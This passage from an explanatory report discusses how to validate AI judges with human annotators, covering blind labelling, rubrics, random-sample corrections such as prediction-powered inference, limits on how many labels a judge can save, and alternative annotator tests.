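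The same thing can happen with cultural errors. Imagine that ten annotators judge 100 responses, and an AI judge accepts all of them, including 20 with an insult that only people from one region recognise. Four annotators come from that region and reject those 20, so each agrees with the judge on 80% of responses. The other six miss the insult but each reject five harmless responses by mistake, so they agree with the judge on 95%. If the researcher drops everyone whose agreement with the judge is below 90%, the four who recognised the insult are removed, and the judge's average agreement with the annotators rises from 89% to 95%.

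### Blind labels, known answers and a second reader

The simplest way to keep an AI judge from influencing annotators is to hide its verdict. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which tests whether models invent facts about their users, an annotator labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's label, its reasoning or the name of the model under test. The annotator and the judge had the same information about each claim, so differences in evidence could not explain their disagreements. This design prevents anchoring on the judge's verdict, but it doesn't stop an annotator from consulting a chatbot.

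Questions with known answers can help catch annotators who copy from a chatbot, provided that chatbots get them wrong. Ordinary attention checks are useless for this because AI passes them easily. Local experts could write items about mistakes that models often make, such as a story in which pakhala is served at a wedding in Odisha. If a competent native speaker gets 90% of such items right and a chatbot gets 50%, a pass mark of eight out of ten would let through 93% of honest annotators but only about 5% of those who copy the chatbot.

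The items should cover facts that experts from different parts of the country agree on. Items that test one region's customs or one group's taste will exclude the people whose disagreement is most valuable. The researcher also has to keep the items private and replace them regularly, since newer models may learn the answers. When annotators review existing labels, false marks like those that Riley and colleagues planted can serve a similar purpose by identifying people who accept whatever they see.

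When a model flags a set of labels as suspicious, another person should decide what to do with them. For example, in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a study of which jobs AI could affect, human and AI adjudicators chose between the researchers' label and an existing one where the two differed. The labels appeared in random order without their sources. But the researchers had favoured cases in which their own label had a visible advantage, and they warn that the result cannot be generalised to all disagreements. They recommend sampling the disputed cases at random and using adjudicators with experience of the jobs.

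For the Hindi translations, a new native speaker could read 20 randomly chosen passages on which the two rounds disagreed, without knowing which round Gemini had favoured. If the two rounds were equally good, the reader would prefer the same round in 16 or more of the 20 passages only about 1% of the time. A result like that would justify checking the weaker round's annotators individually. The researcher could then remove one person's labels because a Hindi speaker had found them careless, rather than because Gemini disagreed with them.

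The reader should also see some passages on which the model and both rounds agreed. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a review of annotation in education research, describes a system that sends people only the AI labels in which a second model has low confidence. That saves work, but people never see the mistakes that both models make with high confidence. Publishing the judge's agreement with people before and after the researcher removes any labels would show how much of its apparent accuracy came from the filtering.

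## Ways of combining a few human judgments with automated scoring

Suppose a developer has 10,000 responses to grade in one language and can afford 200 careful labels from native speakers. An AI judge has to do most of the grading, but the developer can have the native speakers write the rubric, train the judge, review the cases it flags, or label a random sample used to correct its average score.

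| What people do | New human work for each new model | Can it expose a shared skew? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rubric | None, until the rubric goes out of date | Only if the rubric covers the error |
| Train the judge | Some, if the new model makes different errors | Only if the training labels include similar errors |
| Review flagged cases | Yes | Rarely, because the judge doesn't flag them |
| Label a random sample | Yes | Yes, if the error is common enough to appear in the sample |

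### Experts write the rubric and a model applies it

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of Indian culture and everyday life, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, including linguists, journalists and a Telugu screenwriter. For each question, the experts wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria for what a response should include or avoid, each worth a number of points. A model checks the response against each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

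The criteria give the grading model knowledge it may lack. For example, a model can check whether a response says that people in Odisha don't usually serve pakhala at weddings, even if it never learned this itself. This is particularly useful in IndQA because OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models had failed. Without the criteria, similar models would probably have accepted many of the wrong answers.

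But the rubric covers only what the experts thought of. Suppose a question about an Odia wedding has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. A response that meets the first two scores 80%, even if it also invents a ritual that no criterion mentions. The grading model also has to read Odia well enough to tell whether a response meets a criterion, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often the model and the experts agree on this.

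The main advantage is that the experts work once, and a developer can then grade any number of models. OpenAI plans to use IndQA to track progress within a family of models. The company warns against comparing scores between languages because the questions differ. It also says the selection of questions may disadvantage its own models.

### Human labels train the judge

People can also label examples to train the judge. MENLO's trained judge agreed with the human labels about as well as annotators did, although it later overstated how much a model had improved. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that small judges trained this way can outperform larger general-purpose models. They also ask how well such judges grade models newer than the ones they learned from.

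Two hundred labels would be a small training set for a judge, since MENLO used about 4,400 pairs of responses. A developer also has to keep some labels out of training, because a judge's agreement with the labels it was trained on is weak evidence of how it will grade other responses.

### Why reviewing flagged cases misses shared errors

Another approach is to send people only the cases the automated judge is unsure about. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge checks factual answers, and the system accepts its verdict if the judge is confident. Otherwise, the judge searches the web and tries again. If it is still uncertain, it abstains and flags the case for a person.

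Having people review only the items the judge scores with low confidence is a sensible use of their time if low confidence is a good guide to the judge's errors. It isn't a good guide when the judge and the model share a skew. If both have wrongly learned that pakhala is wedding food, the judge will accept a story that serves it at a wedding with high confidence, and nobody will read the story.

Having people review only the responses a judge rejects can make the estimated acceptance rate less accurate. Suppose a judge accepts 9,000 of 10,000 responses, but native speakers would reject 1,500 of those and accept 300 of the 1,000 it rejects. Native speakers' acceptance rate would then be 78%. Reviewing all 1,000 rejections and restoring those 300 raises the estimate from 90% to 93%, further from 78%, because the review corrects the judge's wrong rejections but none of its wrong acceptances.

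A second AI judge is unlikely to catch what the first one missed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two inexpensive classifiers, which return a confidence score with each verdict, with three AI judges on 5,003 human-labeled rubric judgments. On one classifier's highest-confidence errors, 96.0% of the AI judges' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

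The researchers also simulated passing each classifier's uncertain verdicts to an AI judge. Even with the best confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Some of the shared errors may not be errors, since human raters can follow conventions the rubric doesn't state. Either way, the judges would all miss the same disagreement with people.

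Flagging still helps a developer who wants to fix individual responses. To find shared errors as well, people need to read some responses the judge confidently accepted, and the simplest way to choose them is at random.

### How a random sample corrects the judge's average

Suppose the developer in the same example spends the 200 labels on a random sample instead. The native speakers don't see the judge's verdicts, and the results are:

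| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 75% | 15% |
| Judge rejects | 3% | 7% |

The judge accepts 90% of the sample and people accept 78%, so the judge is 12 points too generous. The developer can subtract this error from the judge's rate on all 10,000 responses:

corrected rate = judge's rate on everything + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

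= 90% + (78% − 90%) = 78%

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this kind of correction for science in general, with examples from fields such as astronomy and ecology. The method requires no assumptions about how the model makes its predictions. Even if the judge is badly biased, the corrected rate will be right on average if the sample is random and the human labels are correct.

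Comparing the judge's acceptance rate on the sample with its rate on all the responses shows whether the sample was typical. In this example, the correction leaves the sample's own estimate of 78% unchanged. If the judge had accepted 92% of the sample but only 90% of all the responses, the sample would probably have contained slightly too many good responses, and the correction would have lowered the estimate.

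How far to lower it depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. The full version of the method therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, λ:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 0, the developer ignores the judge. With λ = 1, this is the simple correction above. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, because the judge's two rates differ only by chance, so the developer can choose the value that makes the estimate most precise. When the judge has graded far more responses than people have, the best value is close to

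λ = covariance of the two verdicts / variance of the judge's verdicts

Counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, the covariance is 0.75 − 0.78 × 0.90 = 0.048, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The best λ is therefore about 0.53. The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the two sets of verdicts:

variance of the estimate ≈ (1 − ρ²) × variance with people alone

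ρ² = 0.048² / (0.78 × 0.22 × 0.09) ≈ 0.15

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 responses | 90% | 0.6 points |
| People alone, 200 responses | 78% | 5.7 points |
| Simple correction (λ = 1) | 78% | 5.7 points |
| Best use of the judge (λ ≈ 0.5) | 78% | 5.3 points |

The estimate from the judge alone is the most precise, but it is also the only one that is wrong. Adding 10,000 of the judge's verdicts to the 200 human labels narrows the margin by less than half a point. About 170 human labels with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 200 without them, which is 15% fewer. The reduction is small because much of the judge's 82% agreement with people is due to chance. Its kappa is only 0.35, mostly because it accepts 15 of every 22 bad responses. A shared skew therefore biases the judge's average and also reduces the number of human labels the judge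 can replace.

These margins assume 200 independent labels. If only five people supplied the labels, and each person's labels were again correlated at 0.05, the margin using human labels alone would be nearly ten points. Adding more AI verdicts would not remove the influence of those five people's habits.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six collections of machine translations in which people had scored every output. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 human scores, combined them with automatic scores for another 800 inputs, and estimated the difference in quality between two translation systems. The 95% confidence intervals based only on scores from one AI judge, GEMBA, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals corrected with the human scores contained it close to 95% of the time, and were consistently narrower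 than intervals based on human scores alone.

When a developer compares two systems, the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their automatic scores. A judge that scores both systems half a point too high can still save many labels, since the shift cancels out. Gao and colleagues also found that people should usually score both systems on the same inputs. Using different inputs increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the collection. In simulations with few labels, the standard version of the test could indicate a difference too readily, so they offer an alternative for such cases.

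The correction applies only to averages. The developer learns that about 22% of the responses are bad but not which ones, so the correction can't turn a poor judge into a good filter or reward model.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

A judge can rank models in the wrong order when they are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and A gets five more right while B gets ten more. If the judge's answers serve as the key, each additional right answer counts as a mistake, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90.

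A random sample of human labels can correct this, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that such a judge can't save many of the labels. Let *b* be the share of the model's responses that are good, and *a* the share of verdicts on which the judge agrees with the human labels. Their theorem is that

if 0.5 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

Because the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², the judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed. A developer who would need 200 labels without the judge still needs at least 100 with it, however many responses the judge grades.

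When *a* is no higher than *b*, the judge is no better at judging than the model is at its task. The judge's agreement with people, *a*, is the share of responses that the judge and people both accept plus the share both reject. The model's score, *b*, is the share both accept plus the share only people accept. So *a* is no higher than *b* only if the responses both reject are no more common than those only people accept. At least half of the judge's rejections are then wrong, so a rejection is weak evidence that a response is bad.

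Even a judge that catches every bad response is subject to the limit under this condition. Suppose 5% of a model's responses are bad, and a judge rejects all of those and an equal number of good ones. Its agreement with people and the model's score are both 95%, and 100 human labels combined with its verdicts are as informative as 190 human labels alone. A judge that rejected 5% of the responses at random would also agree with people more than 90% of the time, and its average score would be exactly right, but it wouldn't reduce the number of human labels needed. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much human work a judge can replace.

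The theorem assumes that the human labels are correct, that every verdict is yes or no, and that the developer chooses responses to label uniformly at random. It covers every method that is right on average and treats the judge as a black box, so a better formula won't overcome the limit. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives a probability rather than a yes or no.

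The theorem doesn't quite cover the earlier example, because the judge agrees with people on 82% of responses, which is higher than the model's score of 78%. A more general version covers judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the human labels can be worth at most 2/ε times their number. In the example, ε is 18/22, so the limit is about 2.4, but the judge makes the labels worth less than 1.2 times their number.

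In practice, AI judges also tended to fall short of the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the possible savings on a large set of exam questions and on comparisons of chatbot responses. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities increased the gain somewhat. These models are now old, but the theorem applies to new ones whenever its conditions hold.

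Automated judges can replace more of the human labels when judging is much easier than the task. Recognising a refusal takes less skill than writing a good response, so a judge could replace most of the human labels for refusals. It is less likely to do so for cultural mistakes, since the judges in JuICE missed more than half of the errors that native readers found. Developers can also divide the responses into groups, such as topics, and sample each one separately, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests this rarely reduced the number of human labels needed by more than half for the strongest models.

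### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Some developers want to know whether an AI judge is good enough to replace human annotators on a particular task. An agreement rate isn't enough to decide this, because annotators also disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with each annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items.

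The researcher sets one annotator aside and measures how well that person and the AI judge each match the remaining annotators on every response. Suppose that out of 100 responses, the judge matches them better on 20, the person matches them better on 25, and the two tie on 55. The judge then does at least as well as the person on 75% of the responses, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 80%.

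Because the judge is much cheaper, the test allows it to be slightly worse. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's figure and uses a t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the reduced figure. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. In this example, the judge would beat an expert (75% against 60%) but not a crowdworker (75% against 70%, which could be chance). The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests.

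The larger allowance for experts reflects their higher cost, but it also lets a judge replace experts despite a larger gap in performance. That may be reasonable for sorting restaurant reviews, but it is harder to justify when a native speaker is included for knowledge the judge lacks.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on the tenth, in which experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations, the task closest to ordinary AI judging. Results also varied within tasks. When scoring photographs of skin lesions, for example, every model that could read images passed on colour but struggled with shape.

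A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes the requirement that the same people label every item, which large datasets such as PRISM can't meet. The researcher repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha must stay above 0.56 with statistical confidence.

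Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the prompt. All the models passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none did on judging how persuasive a text was.

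A judge can also pass overall but fail for a particular group. On the DICES safety ratings, four models passed when Omar and colleagues tested them against the whole pool of annotators. When they ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed in the Latinx group. The same could happen with regions or dialects, for example when only people from one region recognise an insult.

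Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the judge shares with the annotators. They also recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when alpha falls below 0.1. The ratings of offensive comments in D3CODE would probably not qualify, since agreement was at most 0.14 even within a region.

### Whether people can stay in the loop

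One view is that people can't keep up with the demand for evaluation. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that manual annotation is slow and expensive when evaluation has to run continuously during training or across large public rankings. Human studies can also be hard to repeat, even when there is money for it. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on business decisions, found human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks, but warns that adding newer models without repeating the whole study becomes less and less feasible because the organisers lose access to the original experts. If a trained judge already agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, there seems little reason to keep paying for more labels.

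The opposing view is that agreement measured once soon goes out of date. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may not work equally well for different models. The example with 10,000 responses shows how much this can matter. There, the judge accepted 96% of the good responses (75 out of 78) and 68% of the bad ones (15 out of 22). If those two rates also hold for a new model, the developer can work out its true score from the judge's acceptance rate:

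true score = (judge's acceptance rate − 0.68) / (0.96 − 0.68)

Suppose the judge accepts 92% of the new model's responses, which the formula corrects to a score of about 85%, apparently seven points better than the old model's 78%. But the new model may have learned to make errors that the judge tends to miss. If the judge now accepts 80% of the bad responses, the true score is about 74%, and the new model is worse than the old one. Only new human labels would show this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a judge corrected using these two rates can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, especially if the judge is accurate and about half the responses are good. That precision is of little use, however, if the rates were measured on a different model's responses.

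Collecting more verdicts from the judge can't replace human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) considers a judge that prefers a certain style of presentation. If the better responses also tend to have that style, the judge's comparisons can't show how much of its preference is due to quality. The paper proposes using a few trusted labels to test any assumption about this before relying on it. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most developers and researchers either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or make rough adjustments, such as combining several prompts.

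The same argument applies to languages. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude from their tests in 27 languages that developers should validate both the judge and the prompting method in each language before using them. This validation is hardest, and most needed, in languages with few expert annotators. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* observes that developers are most tempted to rely on AI judges in these languages, where the judges are also least consistent.

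The two views conflict less if people and automated judges are used for different tasks. A training run may need millions of scores within days, which only a model can supply. Deciding whether to trust those scores takes far fewer human labels. At 45p per judgment, 200 labels in each of 50 languages would cost £4,500 per model, or £13,500 if three people judged each response. A developer could afford that for every major release, though not for every intermediate version.

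Such a check would be enough to show that a judge is 12 points too generous, as in the example, but not to show whether a new model is two points better than the last one in Yoruba. With 200 labels for each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points, and reducing it to two would take roughly 16 times as many labels.
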